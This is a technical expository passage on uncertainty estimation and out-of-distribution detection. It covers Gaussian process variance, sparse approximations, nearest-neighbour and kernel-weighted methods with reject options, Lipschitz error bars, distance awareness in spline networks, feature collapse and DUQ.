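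Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain why this success is not guaranteed in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*. The theory behind maximum likelihood assumes plenty of data, but data quickly become sparse as the number of input variables grows. The score can have many local peaks and flat stretches, where a search may stop too early. Maximum likelihood also finds the best settings for a given kernel without indicating whether the kernel is unsuitable, for example when a very smooth kernel is fitted to a jagged function. Johnson and colleagues recommend searching over the logarithm of the length scale and comparing several kernels. In their experience, cross-validation usually generalizes worse than maximum likelihood.

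Two other papers from 2026 show the effects of length scales that are too short. *ALABI* presents a method that uses a Gaussian process to approximate a computationally demanding calculation. Its well-fitted length scales were between about 1.6 and 3.2. When the search was deliberately restricted to values between 0.0001 and 0.01, the uncertainty bands became much wider and the mean departed from the true function. In *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes*, the fitted length scale for one variable shrank almost to zero without any such restriction, which made both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates poor. Setting that length scale to the median distance between training inputs, a common rule of thumb, worked better.

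The fitted length scale can also grow with the amount of data. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, study a fixed function of one variable, observed without noise on the interval from −1 to 1. If the function contains no frequencies above some limit, they prove that the estimates from both maximum likelihood and cross-validation eventually grow at least in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of examples. This lower bound rises slowly, by 41% from 100 to 10,000 examples. But the length scale still grows indefinitely as data is added, and so does the distance from the data at which the model becomes uncertain.

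A function this smooth is fully determined by its values on any short interval. Confident extrapolation is therefore justified if the function stays this smooth outside the data, but observations between −1 and 1 cannot establish that it does.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) replaces the standard posterior with one that directly targets the quality of predictive uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the new posterior's predictions were better calibrated than those of standard Gaussian processes when the kernel or noise model was wrong.

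### Variance as a rough estimate of data density

D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the variance as

variance(x) = k(x, x) − [β₁(x)·k(x, x₁) + … + βₙ(x)·k(x, xₙ)],

where the weights βᵢ(x) come from multiplying the inverse matrix by k(x). The bracket resembles a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump on every training input and adds the bumps up to estimate how common inputs are at each place. With an RBF kernel, the variance therefore behaves roughly like a constant minus the density of the training data. This gives a reason to use it for detecting OOD inputs, if one defines these as inputs that are improbable under the distribution of the data.

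The reduction in variance only loosely resembles a density estimate. D'Angelo and Henning state that the weights are never negative, but in the two-point example with ℓ = 1, the example at x = 0 has a weight of −0.11 when the new input is at x = 3. The reduction also levels off as observations accumulate, while a density estimate does not. With a noise variance of 0.1, one observation at a point lowers the variance there from 1 to 0.09, and ten lower it to 0.01, whereas the density estimate would be ten times higher with ten observations than with one. So the variance mainly indicates whether there are data nearby, and much less how common such inputs are.

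The argument also covers only regression. The posterior in classification has no exact formula of this kind, though D'Angelo and Henning saw similar behaviour in a small two-dimensional experiment.

### Bayesian inference alone does not produce the effect

The variance rises because of the kernel, which encodes the learner's prior assumptions. The two-function learner from the first section illustrates this. Suppose its functions are g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probability, and g generates the data with a noise variance of 1. Each observation raises the log odds in favour of g by 0.5 on average, so after 20 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1.

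The two functions differ by 1 at every input, so the epistemic variance is p(1 − p) everywhere, where p is the remaining probability of h. The variance is about 0.00005 both at the training inputs and a million units away, even though the learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If one of the two functions is the true one, the learner's confidence is justified. D'Angelo and Henning use this thought experiment to show that Bayesian inference and OOD detection have no intrinsic connection. Kernels that encode more structure can have a similar effect. For example, a periodic kernel can extend a pattern far beyond the data.

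### The kernels of infinitely wide networks

An ordinary neural network also encodes a prior belief. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its units. If the weights are random and independent, the central limit theorem implies that the outputs approach a joint normal distribution as the number of units grows. An infinitely wide network with random weights is therefore a Gaussian process, and the type of unit determines its kernel. One can compute its Bayesian posterior exactly.

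For one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single input variable and all variances set to 1, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = 1 + (1/2π) √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the vectors (1, x) and (1, x′). D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density analogy fails for kernels like this. The first is that the prior variance is not constant. Here it is 1.5 + 0.5x², which is 1.5 at x = 0 and 51.5 at x = 10, so the learner has different amounts of uncertainty at different inputs before it sees any data. The second is that the kernel depends on angles and on distance from the origin, and not on the distance between the two inputs.

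In the two-point example, the inputs x = −2 and x = 3 are each two units from the nearest training point and three from the other. The RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 gives both inputs a variance of 0.97, while the ReLU kernel gives 1.33 at −2 and 0.53 at 3.

D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 50 two-dimensional points in two concentric rings. An RBF kernel produced high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU kernels did not. They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posteriors of finite networks. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network, so the pattern did not depend on infinite width.

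Cosine units come closer to the RBF kernel. Their kernel contains the term exp(−σ_w²‖x − x′‖²/(2d)), where σ_w² sets the variance of the weights and d is the number of input variables. This term is an RBF kernel with length scale √d/σ_w. The other input-dependent term quickly becomes negligible away from the origin, so a cosine network can have nearly the same uncertainty as a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

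An RBF network is also highly uncertain in gaps between the data, but if its centres are scattered around the origin, the variance due to its weights shrinks far from the origin. Few centres lie that far out, so an input there barely activates any unit, and the output is close to zero (apart from any constant term) whatever the weights are. The class probabilities return to uniform as before, but a rule that abstains when the variance is high would accept the input. Spreading the centres more widely moves the problem further out, and in the limit of infinitely wide spread the network's kernel becomes exactly the RBF kernel.

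The RBF kernel lost its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, then tested whether the variance separated new images of those digits from images of other digits and clothing. They averaged the results over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
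| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel did about as well as the RBF kernel on other digits and slightly better on clothing, although the density argument does not support using it. With a short length scale, the RBF kernel gave some genuine test digits high uncertainty, and with a long one it gave some OOD images low uncertainty. No length scale avoided both errors, because the variance depends on pixel distance, and some OOD images were closer to the training images by that measure than some genuine test images were.

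### The cost of exact inference

Exact inference requires solving equations with the n × n matrix K, where n is the number of training examples. The time grows as n³ and the memory as n², so doubling the number of examples makes the calculation take eight times as long. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples of a robot arm's movements. K would have had about two billion entries, so they used an approximation with 4,096 reference inputs.

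Many approximations use such a set of reference inputs, called *inducing inputs*, through which all information from the data must pass. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) shows that some of these approximations make the variance shrink far from the data instead of growing. The *subset of regressors*, the method used for the robot arm, models the function as a weighted sum of kernels centred on the inducing inputs. This is an RBF network with random weights, and it has the same defect of a variance that tends to 0 instead of 1 far from the inducing inputs.

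If the inducing inputs in the two-point example are 0 and 1, the approximate prior variance at x = 3 is only 0.03. After the two noise-free observations, the approximate variance falls to 0, while the exact Gaussian process gives 0.97. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) describes the same reversal in relevance vector machines, which also use finitely many localized functions. Their uncertainty shrinks away from the data instead of growing.

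The *deterministic training conditional* method fixes this by adding back the part of the prior variance that the inducing inputs cannot explain. It has the same mean as the subset of regressors, but its variance grows to the full prior value far from the inducing inputs. The *fully independent training conditional* method makes the same correction at new inputs and also treats the training inputs more accurately.

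A newer method, *stochastic variational Gaussian processes* (SVGP), can handle very large datasets because the amount of computation in a training step depends on the number of inducing inputs and not on n. Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* that SVGP treats the values at the inducing inputs as observations. In their one-dimensional example, SVGP had almost no variance at an inducing input in a region with little data. Inducing inputs are more likely to end up far from the data when there are many input variables.

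### Random features and variance starvation

*Random Fourier features* approximate the kernel with m randomly chosen cosine waves, as *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains. The kernel determines how often each frequency is drawn. Multiplying each wave's values at two inputs and averaging the products over all the waves approximates the kernel between those inputs. Inference then reduces to estimating m weights. With few waves, the random frequencies tend to cluster and leave gaps in the functions the model can represent, according to *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (2026).

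The limited number of weights can also make the variance too low. In general, m noise-free observations determine m weights, and the variance is then 0 at every input, however distant. Two points likewise leave no uncertainty for the learner that considers only straight lines. With noise, the variance stays above 0 but can still be much too low. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the term *variance starvation* for this systematic underestimation away from the data.

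Random features can nevertheless preserve a useful rise in variance. Kasparian, Jeske and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics*, a study at a particle accelerator where operators adjust a microwave frequency to keep the nuclear spins in a target aligned. Kasparian and colleagues trained models on frequencies between 140.098 and 140.182 GHz, then moved the frequency gradually outside this range while leaving the other inputs at their measured values. The uncertainty of an exact Gaussian process kept growing, and that of a random-feature approximation also rose substantially. An ordinary neural network with a variance output did not clearly distinguish frequencies inside the training range from those outside it. Training fits that output to the network's errors on the training data, which does not require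 it to grow elsewhere.

The test changed only one input variable. The exact model also used a different kernel, exp(−distance/ℓ), and data from one target sample instead of three. The experiment therefore does not show whether the approximation became as uncertain as an exact Gaussian process with the same kernel and data would have.

### Counting the approximation error as uncertainty

Another approach is to approximate the Gaussian process in a way that never understates its uncertainty. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, add the uncertainty caused by limited computation to the uncertainty caused by limited data. Their method can be thought of as conditioning on only some weighted combinations of the labels. Unused information cannot reduce the variance, so the variance is never below its exact value and falls towards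 it as the computation continues.

The 2024 version made this practical for large datasets, training on 1.8 million examples in a few hours on a single graphics processor. In the one-dimensional example where SVGP was overconfident, the 2024 version's variance remained substantial where there was no data.

The guarantee is relative to an exact Gaussian process with the same kernel, length scale and noise level. In the one-dimensional example, each method fitted its own settings, and none, including the exact Gaussian process, recovered the true ones. If the fitted length scale is far too long, the exact variance is too low, and an approximation with higher variance can still be overconfident.

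## Predicting only from nearby examples

A Gaussian process needs a calculation over all pairs of training examples before it can give a variance. Nearest-neighbour methods don't: they store the examples and, when a new input arrives, find the ones closest to it. Their predictions depend mostly on nearby data, but most of these methods still give an answer, often a confident one, when even the closest examples are far away.

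### Nearest neighbours

A learner using the *k-nearest-neighbour* rule (k-NN) measures the distance from the new input to every training input and picks the k closest examples. It then averages their labels, or takes a majority vote if the labels are classes. A small k makes the prediction sensitive to noise in individual labels, and a large k includes examples too far away to be relevant.

k-NN predicts from the k nearest training points, however distant they are. The monograph *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes it as relying on faraway points where data are sparse. In the two-point example, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1, the point at x = 1 is the nearest neighbour of every input above 0.5. With k = 1, the prediction is therefore 1 at both x = 5 and x = 5,000,000.

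The *fixed-radius* version averages only the examples within a distance h, so some inputs have no neighbours. The monograph's formula returns 0 for those inputs. If the labels are 0 and 1, a program that follows the formula literally assigns them to class 0 instead of abstaining. An empty neighbourhood is a good reason to abstain, but the program needs a separate output to signal abstention.

The idea of refusing to classify an object that is too different from all the stored examples is about a thousand years old. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, quotes the scientist Alhazen (965–1040), who wrote that people recognize an object by looking for its counterpart among the forms stored in their imagination. According to the monograph, Alhazen's version of the nearest-neighbour rule had a reject option for such objects.

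### Kernel-weighted averaging

Nadaraya and Watson separately proposed a smoother method in 1964. It averages all the labels and weights each one by the similarity of its example to the new input:

prediction(x) = [k(x, x₁)y₁ + … + k(x, xₙ)yₙ] / [k(x, x₁) + … + k(x, xₙ)].

The numerator is an RBF network whose weights are the labels. Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator (the *total weight*) both fall to 0, but their ratio does not have to. In the two-point example with ℓ = 1, the ratio simplifies to 1/(1 + e^−(x − 0.5)).

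| Input x | Total weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.9999 |

The prediction at x = 5 equals the posterior in Chow's example because both come from comparing the heights of the same two bell curves.

With more examples, the nearest label still wins. If the two nearest examples are at distances d₁ and d₂, the weight of the farther one relative to the nearer one is

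exp(−(d₂ − d₁)(d₂ + d₁) / (2ℓ²)).

The factor d₂ + d₁ grows as the input moves away from the data, so even a small difference between the distances makes a large difference in weight. With ℓ = 1, an example at distance 100.1 has only 0.00005 times the weight of one at distance 100. Far from the data, kernel-weighted averaging is in effect the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1.

With the kernel exp(−d/ℓ) and ℓ = 1, the prediction is instead 0.73 at every x above 1, and with weights of 1/d it approaches 0.5 as x grows. These values come from the shape of the kernel's tail and contain no information about the true values that far from the training data.

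To decide when to abstain, a learner should therefore use the total weight or the distance to the nearest example, not the prediction. The two signals differ when there are many examples. A thousand examples four length scales away have a total weight of 0.34, more than the 0.14 of a single example two length scales away. The nearest distance depends on only one example, so a single stray or mislabelled one can make a region look familiar.

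Some implementations treat a small total weight as a numerical problem. *Kernel Learning for Regression via Quantum Annealing Based Spectral Sampling* (2026) approximates the kernel with random features. The approximated values can be negative and cancel out, which brings the denominator close to zero. The method squares the kernel values to prevent this and adds a small constant to the denominator for robustness.

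Such a constant acts like an extra example with label 0 and the same weight for every input. If the constant in the two-point example is 10⁻⁶, the prediction switches from near 1 to near 0 at about x = 6.3, where there are no data. At x = 10 it is practically 0, but without the constant it would be 0.9999. A program that checks the total weight before dividing could abstain at both inputs.

Dividing by the total weight helps when the learner must answer. Heimes and van Heuveln (2002), in *The normalized radial basis function neural network*, report that normalizing the units of an RBF network improves its extrapolation. If the true function levels off beyond the data, the nearest label is a better guess than 0. But normalizing also removes the network's return to a neutral value far from the data, which made it useful for abstention.

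The same normalization appears in attention, which many neural networks use to combine stored items according to their similarity to a query. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes Nadaraya-Watson regression as an early precursor of attention. Standard attention weights sum to 1 even if no item resembles the query.

A learner can also keep the missing information as a separate uncertainty estimate. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) applies kernel-weighted averaging to the features of a deep network and derives an uncertainty that depends on both the density of the training inputs and the noise in the labels.

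### Locally weighted regression

A weighted average flattens trends. In the two-point example it predicts 0.62 at x = 1, where the observed label is 1. *Locally weighted regression* fits a line instead. For each new input x, the learner computes the similarity of every example to x, and then finds the intercept a and slope b that minimize

k(x, x₁)(a + bx₁ − y₁)² + … + k(x, xₙ)(a + bxₙ − yₙ)².

Locally weighted linear regression fits a line to the examples, giving more weight to those nearer the input x. It uses the line's value at x as the prediction, then discards the line and fits a new one for the next input. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) compares the fit to a rod held by vertical springs, one attached to each data point, with stiffer springs for points nearer to x. The paper also notes that the method reproduces a straight line exactly, however the examples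 are distributed.

This also means that it extrapolates. With two examples, the best line passes through both whatever their weights are, so the prediction at x = 10 is 10. The tiny total weight has no effect, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the best line, just as weakening every spring by the same factor does not move the rod.

| Method (ℓ = 1 where it applies) | Prediction at x = 10 | Source of the prediction |
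|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | the nearest label |
| Kernel-weighted average | 0.9999 | almost entirely the nearest label |
| Locally weighted regression | 10 | the line through the examples |
| Gaussian process mean | 0 | the prior mean |

All four methods use the same two examples and give the most influence to nearby data. If the true function were x², which also fits both examples, the right answer would be 100. A learner can't detect a shortage of nearby data from the fitted line alone. Atkeson and colleagues list dealing with such shortages among the practical requirements of locally weighted learning.

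### Neighbours that disagree and neighbours that are far away

*The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) gave k-NN a way to abstain. The learner finds the k nearest neighbours and answers only if at least k′ of them belong to the same class. Hellman bounded the rule's error rate in terms of the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate possible for someone who knows all the probabilities.

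Like Chow's rule, Hellman's rule handles ambiguity but not novelty. Suppose there are three examples with label 0, at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and three with label 1, at 0.8, 1 and 1.2. One learner uses Hellman's rule with k = k′ = 3. Another rejects an input if the mean distance to its three nearest neighbours exceeds 1.

| Input x | Labels of the three nearest | Mean distance | Hellman's rule | Distance rule |
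|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | answers | answers |
| 0.45 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | rejects | answers |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 9.0 | answers | rejects |

At x = 10 the neighbours agree only because they all lie on the same side of the data. A learner has to apply both rules to detect both problems.

Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains why the share of votes ignores distance. The theory behind it concerns unlimited data, where the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour shrinks to zero with probability one. With finite data the distances vary, and an unusually large one may indicate a class missing from the training set. Adding an "unknown" class does not solve this, because nobody can estimate the distribution of unknown things from the training data.

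Weighting the votes by distance does not solve the problem either. One confidence measure in Dalitz's survey weights each neighbour's vote by 1/d, where d is the neighbour's distance, and divides by the total, so it equals 1 whenever all k neighbours agree, however far away they are. Another measure, due to Dasarathy, is 1 − d₁/d₂, where d₁ is the distance to the nearest example and d₂ is the distance to the nearest example of any other class. In the two-point example, this measure is 1 at the examples, 0 at the midpoint, 0.2 at x = 5 and 0.1 at x = 10.

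Dasarathy's measure gives lower confidence for both ambiguous and remote inputs, and it needs no length scale. But it measures distance relative to the separation between classes. If the two examples were at 0 and 1,000, an input at 1,100 would get a confidence of 0.91, although it is 100 units from the nearest example. Dalitz also warns that the measure is very sensitive to outliers in the training data.

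Dalitz tested rejection by mean distance on two books of Byzantine chant, printed in 1825 and 1847. The training set had 5,462 clean symbols. The test set had 11,549 symbols, including 843 that were broken, touching or unknown and 2,771 that were noise on the page. The rule detected the distorted symbols well, with few false refusals. It was much less reliable on noise, because specks on the paper often resembled the dots and commas of real notation, and distance cannot separate inputs that look the same.

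### The Lipschitz error bar

A distance rule needs some way to decide how far is too far. One way is to assume a limit on how fast the true function f changes. Its *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that its value can change per unit of distance. If the nearest example x₁ is at distance d and has a noise-free label y₁ = f(x₁), then

|f(x) − y₁| = |f(x) − f(x₁)| ≤ L·d.

If the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance, a learner that repeats the label of the nearest training example, at distance d, is wrong by at most L·d. If it answers only when L·d is within its tolerance, its error never exceeds that tolerance. The same idea appears in proofs about learners that ask a mentor (a trusted person or system) for the right action.

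In the two-point example with L = 2 and a tolerance of 0.5, the learner can answer up to 0.25 units from an example. At x = 1.2 it predicts 1, and the true value must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. At x = 5 the error bar is 8, so the learner abstains.

Combining examples can narrow the range of possible true values. At x = 0.5, a prediction based on the nearest label alone could be wrong by 1, which exceeds the tolerance. But the example at 0 limits the true value to between −1 and 1, and the example at 1 limits it to between 0 and 2, so it must lie between 0 and 1. A prediction of 0.5 is therefore wrong by at most 0.5, and the learner can answer.

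The error bar is reliable only if L is large enough. Noise-free data can rule out some values that are too small. For example, if two labels differ by 1 over a distance of 1, L must be at least 1. But the function may be steeper between the examples or beyond them, so the data cannot confirm that L is large enough.

Suppose the learner sets L = 1, the steepest slope it has observed, but the true function falls by 3 per unit beyond x = 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the learner answers up to x = 1.5, where its error bar is 0.5 but its actual error is 1.5. Underestimating L by a factor of three makes the error bars three times too short and lets the learner answer three times too far from the example. With the correct value, L = 3, it would stop at about x = 1.17. Overestimating L keeps the guarantee but lowers coverage.

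If the function jumps, as a class label does at the boundary between two classes, no finite L is large enough. One can instead apply the bound to the probability of each class, if that probability changes gradually.

L plays much the same role as the length scale of a Gaussian process. Both are assumptions about how quickly the function can change, and they can be confirmed only where there are data. Far from the data, however, L·d grows without limit, while the variance under an RBF kernel levels off at its prior value.

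Noisy labels require more neighbours. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* proves a guarantee that allots half the tolerance to noise and half to distance. If labels lie between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.2 with 95% probability at a given input requires, under the theorem, averaging at least 220 neighbours and enough data for them to lie within 0.1/L of the input. If a random training input has a 1% probability of falling that close, the theorem requires 44,000 examples. That probability usually shrinks quickly as the number of input variables grows.

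The monograph also bounds the average error over all inputs by dividing the input space into a region with enough data and a remainder. The bound allows "potentially disastrous regression error" in the remainder because inputs rarely land there. The average error can therefore be low even if errors are very large on rare inputs, where a distance rule would abstain.

*Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) gives a similar bound for kernel-weighted averaging with a kernel that is zero beyond a distance h. The error is at most L·h plus a term that grows as the density of training inputs falls. Below a certain density, the bound no longer limits the error because the denominator of that term reaches zero.

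### A test of distance awareness

A model has *distance awareness* if its stated uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training data. The error bar L·d has this property by construction. A more elaborate model that builds its error bar from several parts can lose this property even if every part has it.

In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) found such a case in networks built from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called *knots*. The knots are chosen from the training inputs. The network passes each input variable through its own splines and adds up the results. An earlier method, DAREK, gives each spline an error bound that is zero at its knots and positive between them, then combines the bounds.

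Suppose there are two input variables and two knots, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first variable has knots at −1 and 1, and the second at 0 and 2. The summed interpolation error is zero at both real knots and also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), which are each two units from the nearest real knot. Ataei and colleagues call these extra points *fictitious knots*. Similarly, a model trained on a 5-year-old who is 110 cm tall and a 40-year-old who is 190 cm tall would count a 5-year-old who is 190 cm tall as close to its training data.

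With m knots and n input variables, the grid has mⁿ points, of which only m are real knots. Five knots and two variables give 20 fictitious knots, and 15 knots and 100 variables give about 4 × 10¹¹⁷.

To measure the effect, Ataei and colleagues defined *sampled distance awareness* (SDA) as the share of random test points at which the uncertainty does not fall in the direction directly away from the nearest knot. An uncertainty estimate unrelated to distance scores about 50%.

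Ataei and colleagues' repair, *drainage*, computes a second quantity that rises in proportion to the distance from the nearest real knot. Outside a small box around each real knot, the model reports the larger of this quantity and the original bound. They prove that this restores distance awareness if the second quantity rises steeply enough. The network needs no retraining, and the reported uncertainty never falls below the original bound.

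They tested this on a function of two variables and on a task with 100 variables, locating faces in photographs.

| Model | SDA, 2 variables | SDA, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Spline network, one layer | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Spline network, two layers | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| One layer with drainage | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Two layers with drainage | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Ensembles of five spline networks | 45–53% | 50–52% |
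| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |

The ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much separately trained networks disagree, did no better than chance. The uncorrected spline networks scored higher with 100 variables than with two, despite the enormous number of fictitious knots. Ataei and colleagues say the problem weakens the guarantee but need not have a large effect in practice. They add that an average over random test points can understate a failure concentrated near the grid.

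SDA depends only on the direction in which uncertainty changes, not on the size of the change. A model that reported the same uncertainty everywhere would score 100%, because its uncertainty never falls. The test also measures distance from the knots rather than from all the data. In the two-variable experiment, 1,000 training points covered the whole test area, but only five were knots. As a result, many test points that counted as far away had training examples close by.

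The drainage term, like the Lipschitz error bar, is a slope times a distance. But its slope only has to be steep enough to make the uncertainty rise, and need not exceed the true function's rate of change. Ataei and colleagues suggest replacing the drainage term with a Lipschitz-based one, which would also bound the error.

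## Measuring distance in the features of a deep network

The obvious distances are a poor guide to whether two photographs or two sentences are alike. For example, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, so the distance between the two pictures is √1,024 = 32. A plain grey picture differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, which gives a distance of 16, so it counts as closer to the original than the shifted stripes do.

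Text has the same problem, since "the patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, therefore ask for a distance suited to the data. For sentences, it should reflect how similar their meanings are, not how many edits turn one into the other.

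A learner can also compare inputs by the features that a deep network's layers compute. A linear layer turns the last set of features, which may contain 512 numbers, into class scores. Training moves images of the same class close together in this *feature space*, even if their pixels differ greatly. Most deep methods that abstain based on distance therefore measure it in feature space.

### Feature collapse

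Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, and they can discard other information about the input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, that both follow a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random flips, so the best possible classifier uses only x₁.

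Suppose the network receives the input (1, 1000). Its second value is about a thousand standard deviations from the training data. But if the network's only feature is x₁, the input's feature value is 1, like that of many training examples. Any kernel or distance applied to that feature will rate the input as close to the training data.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ stands for. The classifier should take a value of 1,000 into account if x₂ is a medical measurement, but should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, in which case abstaining would be a false refusal. The training data can be identical in both cases, so we cannot determine from them whether ignoring x₂ is a mistake.

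*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same point in feature space. No distance computed from those features can then separate the inputs.

The problem is worst when all the training data are of one kind. A network can sort X-rays by disease without features that distinguish X-rays from other images, because every training image is an X-ray. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They assume that an input consists of two independent parts, one that determines its domain (such as X-rays) and one that carries information about its class. They also assume that training finds the most compressed features that still suffice to predict the class. Such features contain no information about the domain.

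Real training does not compress this far, but the effect is still large. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, models trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

Features from a more broadly trained network had the opposite weakness. Yang and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour distances in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. At the same kind of threshold, this method accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but it also accepted 79.7% of images from the right domain that belonged to unknown classes. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend first removing images from other domains with a filter based on DINOv2, then detecting unknown classes with the classifier's own features.

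### DUQ and its class centroids

*Deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts an RBF network on top of a deep one. Each class c has a *centroid* e_c, a reference point in feature space, and a weight matrix W_c that selects the features relevant to the class. The score of class c is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

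where f(x) is the list of features, n is the number of coordinates of the centroid and σ is the length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to 0 when no class fits. A softmax has no such output.

DUQ is trained to decide separately for each class whether an example belongs to it. The loss for an example is −log K_c for the correct class plus −log(1 − K_c) for every other class, which pulls the features towards the correct centroid and pushes them away from the rest. Centroids were unstable in earlier attempts to train such networks, so DUQ makes each centroid a moving average of the features of its class, which typically keeps between 99% and 99.9% of its old value at each step.

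This loss determines where training examples go in feature space but not where unfamiliar inputs go. DUQ therefore adds a *gradient penalty*,

λ(‖∇ₓ(K₁ + … + K_C)‖² − 1)²,

where C is the number of classes, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the total score changes as the input changes. A one-sided penalty would apply only to gradients above 1. A network that maps every input to the same point has a gradient of 0 and would escape it. The two-sided penalty also applies to gradients below 1, so the score must respond to some change in the input.

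A network can satisfy the penalty without responding to every change in its input. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the gradient can lie entirely along x₁, so the network ignores x₂. van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative and note that collapse remains mathematically possible. But in a two-dimensional test, the two-sided penalty kept high confidence near the data, while the one-sided penalty left patches of high confidence elsewhere.

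They also tested DUQ on two pairs of image collections, training on one collection and treating the other as OOD. The table gives the AUROC for each pair as of 2020.

| Method | Clothing (FashionMNIST) against digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) against house numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without it | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
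| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

On the clothing data, the RBF output accounted for nearly all of the gain over a softmax network. On the photographs, however, DUQ without the penalty did worse than a softmax network. van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the greater variety within each class makes feature collapse more likely.

The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made training about as slow as training all five members of the ensemble, although DUQ made predictions about four times faster than the ensemble.

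DUQ did not scale well to more classes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, where the data is split among 100 classes and the centroids become very noisy. Liu and colleagues found that the two-sided penalty could make deep networks unstable during training and restricted them too much on CIFAR-100.

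### Why predict uniform probabilities where nothing is known

Liu and colleagues treat predicting the class of an unfamiliar input as a game. The model assigns a probability to each class, and an opponent called nature then picks the true class that maximizes the model's loss. One suitable loss is the *Brier score*, which is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the assigned probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

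With ten classes, a model that gives a wrong class a probability of 1 has a loss of 2. A model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, whichever class is correct. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below 0.1, and its loss exceeds 0.9 if the least probable class is correct. The uniform prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a wider family of losses, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use in training.

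For familiar inputs, the model should keep its trained prediction. The best overall prediction is a mixture,

p(y | x) = p_trained(y | x) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(unfamiliar),

where K is the number of classes. The formula that Meinke and Hein built from two densities has the same form. To use it, a model must be able to judge how likely an input is to be familiar, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it needs some awareness of its distance from the training data.

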